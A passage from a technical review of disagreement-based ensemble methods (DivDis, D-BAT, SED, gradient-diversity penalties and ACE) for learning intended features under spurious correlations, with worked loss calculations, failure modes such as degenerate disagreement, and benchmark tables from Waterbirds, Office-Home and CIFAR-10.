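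Rubinstein and colleagues wanted to improve both accuracy on shifted data and detection of unfamiliar inputs. They trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, which depicts the same kinds of objects in drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Averaging five SED models gave 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 44.7% for a single model and 46.5% for an ordinary ensemble with varied training settings.

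Their versions of DivDis and D-BAT reached 41.8% and 45.2%, even though both used unlabeled ImageNet-R images as target data. They trained D-BAT's models together on frozen features, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues recommend training separate networks in sequence, so this isn't a full test of D-BAT.

SED's advantage came from averaging. When Rubinstein and colleagues used test labels to pick the best of the five models, SED did no better than the ordinary ensemble with varied settings, so there is little sign that any one SED model had learned a better feature. SED also has no obvious way to learn one under complete correlation. The hardest images in Waterbirds-CC might show small or partly hidden birds, but every waterbird would still be on water.

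To detect unfamiliar inputs, Rubinstein and colleagues take the highest probability that any model gives to each class and average these values over the classes. When the models are fully confident, this score is proportional to the number of different classes they predict. With it, SED had the best detection results, but sometimes very low classification accuracy. The ensemble that best recognized slightly corrupted photographs ranked a corrupted photograph above an ordinary one 68.1% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the next best method. But its five models gave five different answers to every ordinary photograph, and its classification accuracy was 1.0%. Another SED ensemble, tuned to recognize unfamiliar objects, kept an accuracy of 82.9%, but on one of its two test sets it was only 0.2 points better at detection than DivDis and D-BAT.

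In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) use blurring for a narrower purpose, to help satellites and drones flag images unlike their training data. They attach five small heads to a frozen spiking network, which communicates in brief pulses and can save energy on suitable hardware. The heads would otherwise tend to make similar predictions.

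During training, about 30% of the images in each batch are blurred. The heads are trained to classify the sharp images correctly, and the loss rewards them for differing on the blurred ones. For each blurred image, the reward is 0.3 times the average KL divergence between a head's prediction and the mean prediction of all the heads.

Anumasa and colleagues chose blur after testing five separately trained networks on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. The entropy of the networks' average prediction, which is higher when the prediction is less certain, was 0.076 on clean images, 0.104 after a 90-degree rotation and 0.752 after heavy blurring. Random noise raised it to 0.650, but they preferred blur because it preserves the main areas of color and the rough layout of a scene.

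With three backbones and five heads on each, the method matched or beat an ensemble of five full networks at recognizing images from two other aerial collections. It used about 38% fewer parameters and 40% fewer backbone runs.

Blur can hide a cow while leaving the green of the grass, so a head that relies on the background could stay confident while one that relies on the animal became unsure. The training objective gives only a small reward for separating features this way. If the background head gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and the animal head gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.10. It rises to 0.37 if the heads give 0.9 and 0.1, which they could do just by giving opposite answers whenever an image is blurred. Anumasa and colleagues designed the method to detect unfamiliar images, and their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that it finds new features.

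### Pushing input gradients apart

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), a year before DivDis and D-BAT, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues tried to make models differ without extra inputs. Their method compares the models' input gradients. A model's input gradient at an image lists how much its output would change if each part of the input increased slightly.

If an input consists of two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, a model that uses only the background might have the gradient (0, 1), and one that uses only the animal might have (1, 0). The dot product of two gradients multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is 1 for two copies of the background model and 0 for the background model paired with the animal model.

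The method trains all the models at once, typically 8 to 96 of them, and minimizes

Σ *C*(*i*) + λ Σ ∇*f*ᵢ(*x*) · ∇*f*ⱼ(*x*),

where *C*(*i*) is the classification loss of model *i*, ∇*f*ᵢ(*x*) is the gradient of its top score at input *x*, and the second sum runs over all pairs of models and all training inputs. The reasoning is that the labels fix every model's prediction at the training inputs, but the gradients determine how the predictions change nearby. If the gradients differ, the predictions move apart as the inputs become less like the training data.

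Teney and colleagues tested the method on the images made of four small pictures that Lee and colleagues later used for DivDis. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each picture:

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with different random seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
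| 96 with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that picture predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Ordinary training produced models that used only the digit, while training with the penalty produced models that used each of the four pictures. The gains on natural images were smaller. On photographs of activities such as climbing, where the training images show rock and the test images show ice, the best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. A standard penalty on the size of the gradients, which does not compare models, gave 67.0%.

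As Pagliardini and colleagues suspected, two models' gradients can differ even when the models use the same feature. If two models use different pixels of the same digit, their gradients have a dot product of zero. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, found that this tends to happen. They trained models on 16 × 16 versions of the four-picture images, which have 256 pixels but vary in only about 24 independent ways. With a gradient penalty alone, many models relied on one or a few pixels each.

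To solve this, they add a second penalty for gradients that point in unrealistic directions. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to learn how real images vary. They then penalize the distance between each model's gradient and the autoencoder's reconstruction of that gradient. A model that depends on one isolated pixel receives a high penalty, because changing only that pixel is not a realistic variation.

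They also replaced the dot product with the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, so models can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking their gradients. For small random changes to an input, the mutual information between two models' outputs is −½ ln(1 − cos²), which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. The method therefore resembles DivDis in that both train models to be independent, but DivDis does this across a set of target inputs and this method does it across tiny variations of each training input.

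With eight models, using both penalties instead of the squared cosine alone raised the average of the four best accuracies from 63.0% to 76.2%. The 2021 method scored 64.2% in the same comparison, but 73.7% with eight models in its own paper. The later experiments used smoother images and a smaller network, which may explain the difference.

### Which data the gradient methods use

Benoit and colleagues describe both methods as comparing gradients at all the training inputs. The 2021 method trains on no other inputs, but the 2022 method also needs unlabeled images to learn which variations are realistic. Teney and colleagues recommend using images like those expected at test time. For the four-picture images, they used the training and test sets together, without labels, so the autoencoder's training data included every combination of the four pictures. The improvement from the second penalty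 is therefore not evidence that training images alone are enough.

Pagliardini and colleagues' objection to a fixed encoder applies to the 2021 method's experiments on natural photographs, but not to its four-picture experiments, in which the models received the pixels directly.

Benoit and colleagues also write that output-based methods beat gradient-based ones by a large margin when the correlation is complete or nearly complete. DivDis's 49-point lead over the 2021 method on Waterbirds-CC supports this, but only DivDis trained on the unlabeled target images, which may explain as much of the gap as the loss does.

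On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues' 2022 method raised accuracy from 68.4% to 82.5%, a gain of 14 points. D-BAT gained 13 or 8.5 points, depending on the target data. D-BAT's final accuracy was higher, but it trained entire networks, while Teney and colleagues trained only linear classifiers on frozen features. Teney and colleagues also used test labels to choose their best model. These results don't show a clear advantage for either approach.

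### New combinations of features

Theorem 3.1 of the D-BAT paper requires target data that combine the features in ways the source data do not, and whether a substitute for deployment data works depends largely on whether it does the same. An image of a zero above a frog breaks the link between digit and vehicle, as does a generated image with a new pairing. Blurring a photo of a cow on grass keeps the cow and the grass together, so it adds no new combination.

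The gradient penalty also depends on new combinations, though on a very small scale. It is based on what would happen if one part of an image changed slightly while the rest stayed the same. This helps only if the change affects a real feature, such as the shape of the animal. The 2022 method learned to recognize such changes from images that already contained the missing combinations.

Someone who knows which features to separate can make the images themselves, as Sagawa and colleagues did when they pasted birds onto new backgrounds. Without that knowledge, the best options are images from a related domain or a generative model, but it is hard to check whether those images contain the right combinations of features.

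## When heads disagree without learning different features

DivDis and D-BAT compute their disagreement losses from the heads' predictions alone, so heads with the right pattern of predictions get a low loss whatever features they use. Disagreement is degenerate when it gives a low loss but the heads have not learned different meaningful features.

The table applies both methods' formulas to a head that classifies by background, paired with several possible second heads. In the target pictures, the two animals are equally common, as are the two backgrounds, and animal and background conflict in half of the pictures. Every head is 90% confident except the undecided one, and DivDis's label distribution assigns one half to each class.

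| Second head | Mutual information (DivDis) | KL term (DivDis) | Agreement loss (D-BAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies by animal | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Copies the background head | 0.22 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Outputs "cow" for every target picture | 0 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Reverses the background head on every target picture | 0.22 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Reverses it on an arbitrary half of them | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Gives each class 0.5 on every target picture | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

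DivDis's terms have the same values for the animal head, the head that reverses half of its answers and the undecided head. D-BAT's loss is lower for the head that reverses all of its answers and for the undecided head than for the animal head.

A head can fit the source labels and contradict them on similar target images only if the network can distinguish source images from target images. Whether it can depends largely on how similar the two sets look.

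### One class for every target picture

A head that outputs "cow" for every target picture is independent of every other head, so DivDis needs its KL term to penalize such a head. Leaving the term out caused the five-point drop on Waterbirds-CC mentioned earlier. Lee and colleagues found that it also lowered worst-group accuracy by four to six points on three other completely correlated tasks. On the task with heavy makeup and big lips, for example, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.5% to 67.4%.

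The worst-group scores show that the selected heads didn't collapse to one class without the KL term, because a head that always predicts the same class scores 0% on the worst group. But the scores don't show what the other head learned. If it were constant, its mutual information with a bird classifier would be zero, and the bird classifier would still score well.

A head can also collapse without recognizing which pictures are target data. Suppose every target picture shows either a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The rule "cow if the animal is a cow or the background is grass" fits all the source labels and outputs "cow" for every target picture. The KL term penalizes this rule too, but it restricts only the head's average prediction, so a head that outputs "cow" for an arbitrary half of the pictures has a KL term of zero.

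### Reversing the answer on unfamiliar inputs

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice of target data can introduce a new shortcut. D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when it is easier to tell the source and target data apart than to learn those features.

Suppose all the source photographs were taken by day and all the target photographs at dusk. Model 1 classifies by background. Model 2 can do the same in daylight and reverse its prediction at dusk, which fits every source label and contradicts model 1 on every target photograph. The only new feature it needs is brightness, which is probably easier to learn than the shape of an animal.

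This failure can be hard to notice. If animal and background conflict in every target picture, the reversed background rule classifies them all correctly, so labeling more of them would not reveal the failure. The model would still output "camel" for a cow on sand in daylight.

DivDis penalizes complete reversal but not reversal on half of the target data. If half of the target photographs were taken at dusk, a head that reversed the background head's answer only on those would agree with it half of the time. If both classes were equally common in each half, the mutual information and the KL term would be zero.

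A related problem occurs in ordinary ensembles whose members train together to make their combined prediction accurate. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that members can inflate their apparent diversity without becoming more diverse, which severely harms generalization. For example, two models that both predict a temperature of 20 degrees could shift their predictions to 10 and 30, which would make them look much more diverse while keeping their average at 20. D-BAT prevents this coordinated shift by freezing model 1, but model 2 can still reverse model 1's answers.

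The most direct remedy is to use target data that differ from the source data only in how the features combine. Waterbirds-CC comes close because its source and target images were made in the same way.

Daniels and colleagues consider disagreement over unrelated features a fundamental limitation of these methods, including their own. They suggest penalizing the distance between the network's representations of source and target inputs, a technique from domain adaptation. If the two sets of representations look the same, a head can't use them to reverse its answer only on target inputs.

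However, this penalty could also remove the information that disagreement training needs. Cows always appear on grass in the source data but not in the target data, so a backbone that preserves both animal and background will produce different combinations of features for the two datasets. To make the distributions identical, it would have to discard at least part of this information. A weaker penalty that matched only the average representations could leave both features intact, because each can be equally common in the two datasets. Daniels and colleagues leave this idea for future work.

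Source accuracy detects only some of these failures. Daniels and colleagues attribute D-BAT's poor results when models are selected by total validation loss to "overfitting" of its disagreement loss. Loss on held-out source data predicted D-BAT's test error much better, so the failed models probably misclassified source images too. A model that reversed its answers only on target data would still classify source images correctly, so source accuracy would not detect the failure.

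### Undecided heads

DivDis heads can lower their mutual information just by becoming less confident on the target data. In an extreme case, which follows from the formulas but which Lee and colleagues do not discuss, both heads are certain of the correct label on every source picture but give each class a probability of 0.5 on every target picture. For each pair of classes, the product of the two heads' probabilities is then 0.25 on every target picture, so the estimated joint probability is also 0.25. Each head's average prediction is 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25 too. Every logarithm in the mutual information is therefore ln 1, and the mutual information is zero. The KL term is also zero if the chosen label distribution is one half for each class.

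Both terms are then at their minimum, although neither head has learned anything about the target data. One such head is enough to bring the mutual information to zero. If head 2 gives the same probabilities for every target input, the average product of the two heads' probabilities equals the product of their averages, whatever head 1 predicts. For Waterbirds-CC, head 2 could give "landbird" a probability of 0.77 on every target image. Its KL term would also be zero, because this matches the source label shares.

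Heads can't become undecided about everything if some target pictures look just like source pictures. Suppose they remain 90% confident about cows on grass and camels on sand, and give 0.5 only for the conflicting pictures. When half the target pictures conflict (a mix rate of 0.5), the undecided heads' mutual information is 0.05 nats and the correct pair's is zero, so the loss favors the correct pair. When all of them conflict (a mix rate of 1), the undecided heads' mutual information is zero and the correct pair's is 0.22 nats, so the loss favors the undecided heads. The problem is therefore greatest when most of the target pictures conflict.

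This failure is easy to detect, because measuring a head's confidence on the target data requires no labels. It would also disrupt active querying, which ranks inputs by the difference between the heads' predictions, because all the differences are zero if both heads give 0.5 everywhere.

A standard remedy is to penalize entropy, which is 0.693 nats for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.325 nats for a prediction of 0.9. ACE has a similar effect because it trains heads towards definite labels. But an entropy penalty only makes predictions more confident, so it would not penalize a head for confidently reversing its answers at dusk.

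### Blended features

Heads can also mix two features instead of learning one each. The table compares an animal head and a background head with two heads that mix these features. The "either" head outputs "cow" if at least one feature suggests a cow, and the "both" head outputs "cow" only if both do.

| Picture | Animal head | Background head | "Either" head | "Both" head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
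| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel | Camel | Camel |

All four heads fit the source labels. The two blends disagree with each other on exactly the same pictures as the animal and background heads do, so if all the heads are equally confident, D-BAT's agreement loss is the same for both pairs. But each blend gets one kind of conflicting picture entirely wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

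The pair of models D-BAT finds depends on model 1. If model 1 classifies by background, a model 2 that contradicts it on every conflicting picture must give the animal's label. If model 1 is the "either" head, training model 2 to disagree with it produces the "both" head. Daniels and colleagues likewise warn that training models one after another is a problem when no feature is much easier than the others, because model 1 then tends to use several features at once.

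DivDis does better in this example when the four kinds of picture are equally common. With fully confident heads, the blended pair has a mutual information of 0.085 nats and KL terms of 0.131 each, while all three values are zero for the correct pair. At other mix rates, DivDis can also favor blends. On the square from the earlier toy problem, its best second boundary at a mix rate of 1 is the diagonal, which gives both coordinates equal weight.

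Daniels and colleagues argue that an entropy penalty makes such blends less likely. In their version of the toy problem, the points form four tight clusters, one in the middle of each quarter. The horizontal and vertical axes run between the clusters, while the diagonal cuts through the middle of two of them and leaves the classifier unsure about many of their points. Penalizing uncertainty therefore pushes the boundary towards one of the axes. The penalty helps only if the features that matter to people also divide the data along sparsely populated regions, which Daniels and colleagues assume. It also doesn't discourage the "either" and "both" heads, whose boundaries can run between clusters too.

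Their experiments suggest that DivDis often learns only one of the two features well. On standard Waterbirds, it reached 91.0% average accuracy on birds but only 72.9% on backgrounds. When one head was trained on background labels instead, background accuracy rose to 92.4%, so the network could learn backgrounds. However, a head that relies on the background alone is penalized on 5% of the images in standard Waterbirds, so the low score isn't clear evidence of blending. The completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA have no such images, and DivDis still did better on the intended feature than on the spurious one in both, although ERM prefers the spurious feature. At least in these experiments, the second head apparently didn't learn to classify the spurious feature cleanly.

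### Proposition 2: seven useless labelings of four pictures

A loss that is lowest for the correct heads may be just as low for many others. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training is an extreme case, since every rule that fits the source labels minimizes its loss. Benoit and colleagues show that requiring disagreement still leaves many bad solutions.

This is their Proposition 2, the result about 2*n* − 1 diverse but useless hypotheses that came up in connection with choosing a head. If the correct labels of four target pictures are 1111, the seven hypotheses are

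1010, 1100, 1001, 0000, 0101, 0011 and 0110.

Of the 21 pairs of hypotheses, three (such as 1010 and 0101) disagree on all four pictures, and the other 18 disagree on exactly two.

The proof uses Hadamard codes, which come from the theory of error-correcting codes. For four inputs, one can build the code as follows:

1. Start with the strings 11 and 10, which agree in one of two positions.
2. Write each string twice, which gives 1111 and 1010.
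3. Write each string followed by its opposite, which gives 1100 and 1001.
4. Add the opposites of all four strings: 0000, 0101, 0011 and 0110.

Any two of these eight strings agree in at most two positions. One of them is the correct labeling, and removing it leaves seven hypotheses. If the correct labels are different, say 1011, flipping the second digit in all eight strings turns 1111 into 1011 and doesn't change how often any two agree.

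Repeating steps 2 and 3 before adding the opposites doubles the length, so the construction works for 8, 16, 32 and so on. Benoit and colleagues state the result for every *n*, but it fails for some values. With three inputs, at most four strings can differ from each other in at least two positions, so there are only three useless hypotheses instead of five. This hardly affects the argument, because large datasets allow a huge number of nearly unrelated labelings. Two random labelings of the 1,199 target images in Waterbirds-CC would agree on 47% to 53% of the images about 95% of the time.

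Some of these useless hypotheses also minimize DivDis's loss. If the correct labels for four inputs are 1100, the labelings 1010 and 1001 each get two right. They are balanced and independent of each other, so their mutual information and KL terms are zero. Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for more classes when the number of classes, *q*, is prime and the number of inputs is a power of *q*. For example, with three classes and nine inputs, there are 26 hypotheses that each get at most three labels right, and any two of them agree on at most three inputs.

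The argument is based on the assumption that a network can fit the source labels while giving the target inputs any labels at all. In that case, n target inputs have 2ⁿ possible labelings, or about 10³⁶¹ for Waterbirds-CC, and no practical number of heads could cover them. Benoit and colleagues therefore think success depends on which labelings the network tends to learn.

### The network and its pretraining

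To test how much the network matters, Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Eight of the ten combinations were pretrained on ImageNet, five of those without its labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home. The D-BAT scores are for its second model and the DivDis scores for the better of two heads.

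| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ResNet50, SwAV (no labels) | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| ResNet50, SimCLRv2 (no labels) | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% |
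| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 (no labels) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE (no labels) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, Dino (no labels) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet50, trained to resist small image changes | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
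| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

On Waterbirds-CC, the best network beat the second best by 10.5 points for D-BAT and 21.1 for DivDis. On Office-Home, the gap was 17.3 points for D-BAT and 14.8 for DivDis. DivDis's best Waterbirds-CC score is below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. This may be because Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the images and turned off data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images).

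The best network differed between the two datasets. ResNet50 trained with ImageNet labels did best on Waterbirds-CC. This may be partly because ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so the network had already learned to distinguish birds. That can't be the whole explanation, because DivDis reached only 22.7% with the vision transformer trained with the same labels.

ERM accuracy is a poor guide to which pretrained network will work with D-BAT. ERM scored highest on Waterbirds-CC with MoCo-v2, but D-BAT improved on that score by only 0.5 points. With MAE, ERM scored 11.9% and D-BAT improved on it by almost 44 points. ImageNet accuracy was no better a guide, since MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was never the best choice in these tests.

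Disagreement training can also do much worse than ERM with some networks. With Dino, DivDis scored 10.3% on Office-Home, about 45 points below ERM. DivDis beat ERM on this dataset with only three of the ten networks, and D-BAT never gained more than about six points. The choice of network mattered far more on Office-Home than the disagreement loss did.

Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture or pretraining method, or finding an automatic way to choose a good network. They didn't test either idea. Comparing ten networks currently requires labeled target data, which defeats much of the purpose of these methods.

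### Why more hypotheses did not help

The earlier results for two to five hypotheses on Waterbirds-CC used the second-best network for each method, and adding hypotheses never raised the score to that of the best network. The same was true on Office-Home, where D-BAT's best score rose only from 61.9% with two models to 62.6% with three and stayed there. DivDis's score fell from 55.9% with two heads to 53.1% with five.

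On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models scored about 12 points below its second. These later models were trained to disagree with all the earlier ones, including one that was already fairly good. With two classes, they can't do this completely, because when models 1 and 2 give opposite answers for an image, any later model must agree with one of them.

DivDis's loss also becomes hard to minimize with many heads. Benoit and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the cause is averaging over all pairs of heads, and that this becomes a problem above about eight heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical, fully confident heads add only 0.0003 nats to the average mutual information, and separating them barely lowers the loss. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead of the average, which would at least discourage exact copies.

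Four heads helped on Lee and colleagues' images made of four small pictures, but each picture had been planted as a feature that could predict the label. The number of useful rules in natural images is unknown, and an extra head may just learn another arbitrary way to disagree.

### Target data that reverse which network works

A network that works with one set of target data can fail with another, even when the source data stay the same. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT using a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a simple network of fully connected layers) and ResNet18 (a small convolutional network).

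The task was to divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer formed one group, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks formed the other. The researchers also took two artificial ways of dividing the images from earlier work by Atanov and colleagues, who had searched for labelings that networks learn easily. One suited MLPs particularly well and the other suited ResNet18. They then constructed the data as follows:

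1. The source data contained only images on which the correct labels and both artificial labelings agreed. An MLP trained by ERM should therefore learn the MLP labeling, and ResNet18 should learn the ResNet labeling.
2. In one set of target data, the MLP labeling was wrong for every image and the ResNet labeling was wrong for half.
3. In the other set, the ResNet labeling was wrong for every image and the MLP labeling was wrong for half.

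There were about 12,000 source images and 24,000 target images. D-BAT's test accuracy, on held-out images like the target data, was:

| Target data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP labeling always wrong, ResNet labeling wrong half of the time | 89.2% ± 0.8 | 56.7% ± 0.8 |
| ResNet labeling always wrong, MLP labeling wrong half of the time | 55.4% ± 0.3 | 77.0% ± 0.7 |

These results arise because D-BAT trains model 2 to contradict model 1 on the target data. If model 2 always does so, it is right about every target image when model 1 is wrong about all of them, but only half the images when model 1 is wrong about half. When the researchers moved gradually from one set of target data to the other, one network's accuracy fell steadily towards chance while the other's rose.

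A repeat of the experiment used a vision transformer and ResNet18. On the target data designed for the transformer, it scored 76.4% and ResNet18 scored 58.1%. On the other set, the transformer scored 68.1% and ResNet18 scored 79.0%. The reversal was less extreme than before, since the transformer stayed well above chance on both sets.

Benoit and colleagues compare the construction to an adversarial attack because they chose the data knowing what each network would learn. Natural data are unlikely to be this extreme, and the researchers didn't run the experiment with DivDis. But the experiment exposes a difficulty with the mix rate. D-BAT depends on how often model 1's rule conflicts with the intended one, and different networks may learn different rules. Someone who carefully counted the cows on sand could still have the wrong number if the network had learned to use the color of the sky.

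### The agreement score

Proposition 2 shows that useless sets of hypotheses exist, but training doesn't pick labelings at random. Neural networks learn some rules much more easily than others, and an arbitrary labeling such as 1010 may be very hard to learn once there are thousands of pictures. Benoit and colleagues used an agreement score to test whether this preference persists under disagreement training.

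A hypothesis is scored by using it to label a set of images, then training two new networks on those labels from different starting weights. The score is the share of unseen images on which the two networks give the same answer. A high score means that the network learns the hypothesis consistently. If the labels are arbitrary, the two networks have no common pattern to learn and agree less often.

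For comparison, they also scored the correct labels and a random hypothesis, which was correct on the source data but arbitrary elsewhere. All the networks in this test were ResNets without pretraining:

| Hypothesis | CIFAR-10: agreement score | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Waterbirds: agreement score | Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
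| Random | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The D-BAT and DivDis hypotheses scored about as high as the correct labels, and far above the random hypothesis. On CIFAR-10, this also held for MLPs and vision transformers, with scores between 0.85 and 0.90. The extra loss did not push the networks towards arbitrary labelings. This is good evidence against a simple reading of Proposition 2, in which every labeling that satisfies the loss is equally likely.

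But the reply doesn't show that the methods avoid degenerate disagreement, because a rule can be easy to learn and still be useless. A head that always outputs "cow" would have an agreement score close to 1. A head that reverses a background rule at dusk would probably score well too, since brightness and background are both easy to detect. In the table, the hypotheses were learned consistently but were barely better than chance on CIFAR-10 and far worse than chance on the smallest Waterbirds groups.

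The agreement score is a poor guide to accuracy, as results with and without pretraining show. ImageNet pretraining raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 28.9% to 81.3%, while its agreement score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. D-BAT's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 59.1%, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.86. With pretraining, the two methods had the same score, but their worst-group accuracies were 22 points apart.

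## ACE: disagreement on a chosen share of inputs, and its use in AI oversight

When few target inputs have conflicting features, DivDis and D-BAT both reward too much disagreement. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trains the heads to disagree on at least a user-chosen share of the target inputs and applies no disagreement pressure to the rest. Daniels and colleagues published its loss in September 2025.

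### One training step

Like DivDis, ACE trains two heads on a shared backbone. Both heads minimize cross-entropy on a batch of source examples. The user also sets a lower bound on the mix rate, which determines how many target inputs the heads must disagree about. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the two heads give to "cow". On each batch of target inputs, ACE takes these steps:

1. It gives every input two scores. One is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), the probability that head 1 picks "cow" and head 2 picks "camel". The other is (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂, the probability of the reverse.
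2. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, it selects the inputs with the highest scores. Their number is the batch size times the lower bound for that kind, rounded down.
3. It assigns the two heads opposite labels on the selected inputs.
4. It trains each head on its assigned labels and ignores the other target inputs.

If ACE assigns "cow" to head 1 and "camel" to head 2, the loss on that input is

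−ln *p*₁ − ln(1 − *p*₂).

This is the negative logarithm of the input's score, so ACE always selects the inputs on which disagreement already costs the least.

Take a batch of ten target pictures, two of which have conflicting features. Head 1 classifies by background. Head 2 mostly does the same but has begun to respond to the animal:

| Target pictures | Head 1: probability of "cow" | Head 2: probability of "cow" | Score: head 1 "cow", head 2 "camel" | Score: head 1 "camel", head 2 "cow" |
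|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cows on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Three camels on sand | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| One cow on sand | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| One camel on grass | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

A lower bound of 0.2, split evenly, selects one picture for each kind of disagreement, the camel on grass and the cow on sand. Head 1 receives the label that fits the background, and head 2 receives the label that fits the animal. The loss on each picture is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 = 1.02, and it falls to 0.21 once head 2 is 90% confident in the animal. A small initial difference between the heads is enough to select the right pictures, and training then enlarges it.

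ACE can also enlarge the wrong difference. With a bound of 0.4, it would select two pictures of each kind, including a cow on grass and a camel on sand, which have the next highest scores. Head 2 would then train on the label "camel" for the cow on grass, which contradicts the source labels.

ACE's selections are riskiest early in training. When the two heads start out nearly identical, their scores are close to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest where both are unsure. ACE may therefore first select blurred or unusual pictures that have no conflict, and self-training can reinforce these mistakes. To reduce this risk, Daniels and colleagues start the bound at zero and raise it by the same amount after each epoch.

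### What definite labels change

Daniels and colleagues claim three advantages for ACE: it puts decision boundaries in regions with few data points, it can stably train both heads together, and its loss is lowest at the correct pair of hypotheses whenever the bound holds.

The claim about boundaries comes from the definite labels. Like the entropy penalty discussed earlier, these labels discourage uncertainty and help only if the meaningful features divide the data along regions with few data points. The toy dataset in the ACE experiments satisfies this assumption almost by construction, because each of its four clusters has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

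ACE makes joint training easier because each term in its loss, −ln *p*₁ − ln(1 − *p*₂), depends on only one head. Each head therefore has an ordinary classification task until the next batch. D-BAT's agreement loss instead multiplies the heads' probabilities. If both models give "cow" a probability of 0.5, the gradient of that loss is zero and neither model changes. ACE's loss on the same input is 1.39, and its gradient clearly pushes the two heads in opposite directions.

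Training both heads together also avoids D-BAT's dependence on what the first model learns. But the result still depends on the starting point, because ACE builds on whatever small differences the heads have when it begins to select inputs.

### When the correct pair has the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE's loss is proper if and only if neither lower bound exceeds the true share of its kind of conflict. Suppose one head classifies perfectly by animal and the other perfectly by background. If neither bound is too high, ACE can select only pictures on which these heads differ in the required way, and the loss is zero. If a bound is too high, ACE must include a picture on which they don't, so the correct pair has a positive loss.

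By contrast, D-BAT's loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1, and DivDis's is proper only when the two features are independent in the target data. Daniels and colleagues calculated the mix rate that independence would require in each of their more realistic datasets. Their CelebA-CC pairs hair color with gender, unlike the four tasks of the same name that Lee and colleagues used. MultiNLI-CC-Binary is a two-class version of the language task.

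| True mix rate | Rate needed for independence, CelebA-CC | Rate needed for independence, MultiNLI-CC-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The needed rate changes down each column because changing the mixture also changes how common the features are. DivDis's loss is proper at a mix rate of 0.75 on CelebA-CC, while the needed rate on Waterbirds-CC is 0.50. ACE's condition is much easier to meet because a single low bound covers a range of mixtures.

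But a low bound also lets more incorrect pairs of heads reach the minimum loss. For example, if every target picture has conflicting features and the bound is 0.1, a second head can reach zero loss by classifying a tenth of the pictures by animal and copying the background head on the rest. The best bound is therefore as high as possible without exceeding the true mix rate.

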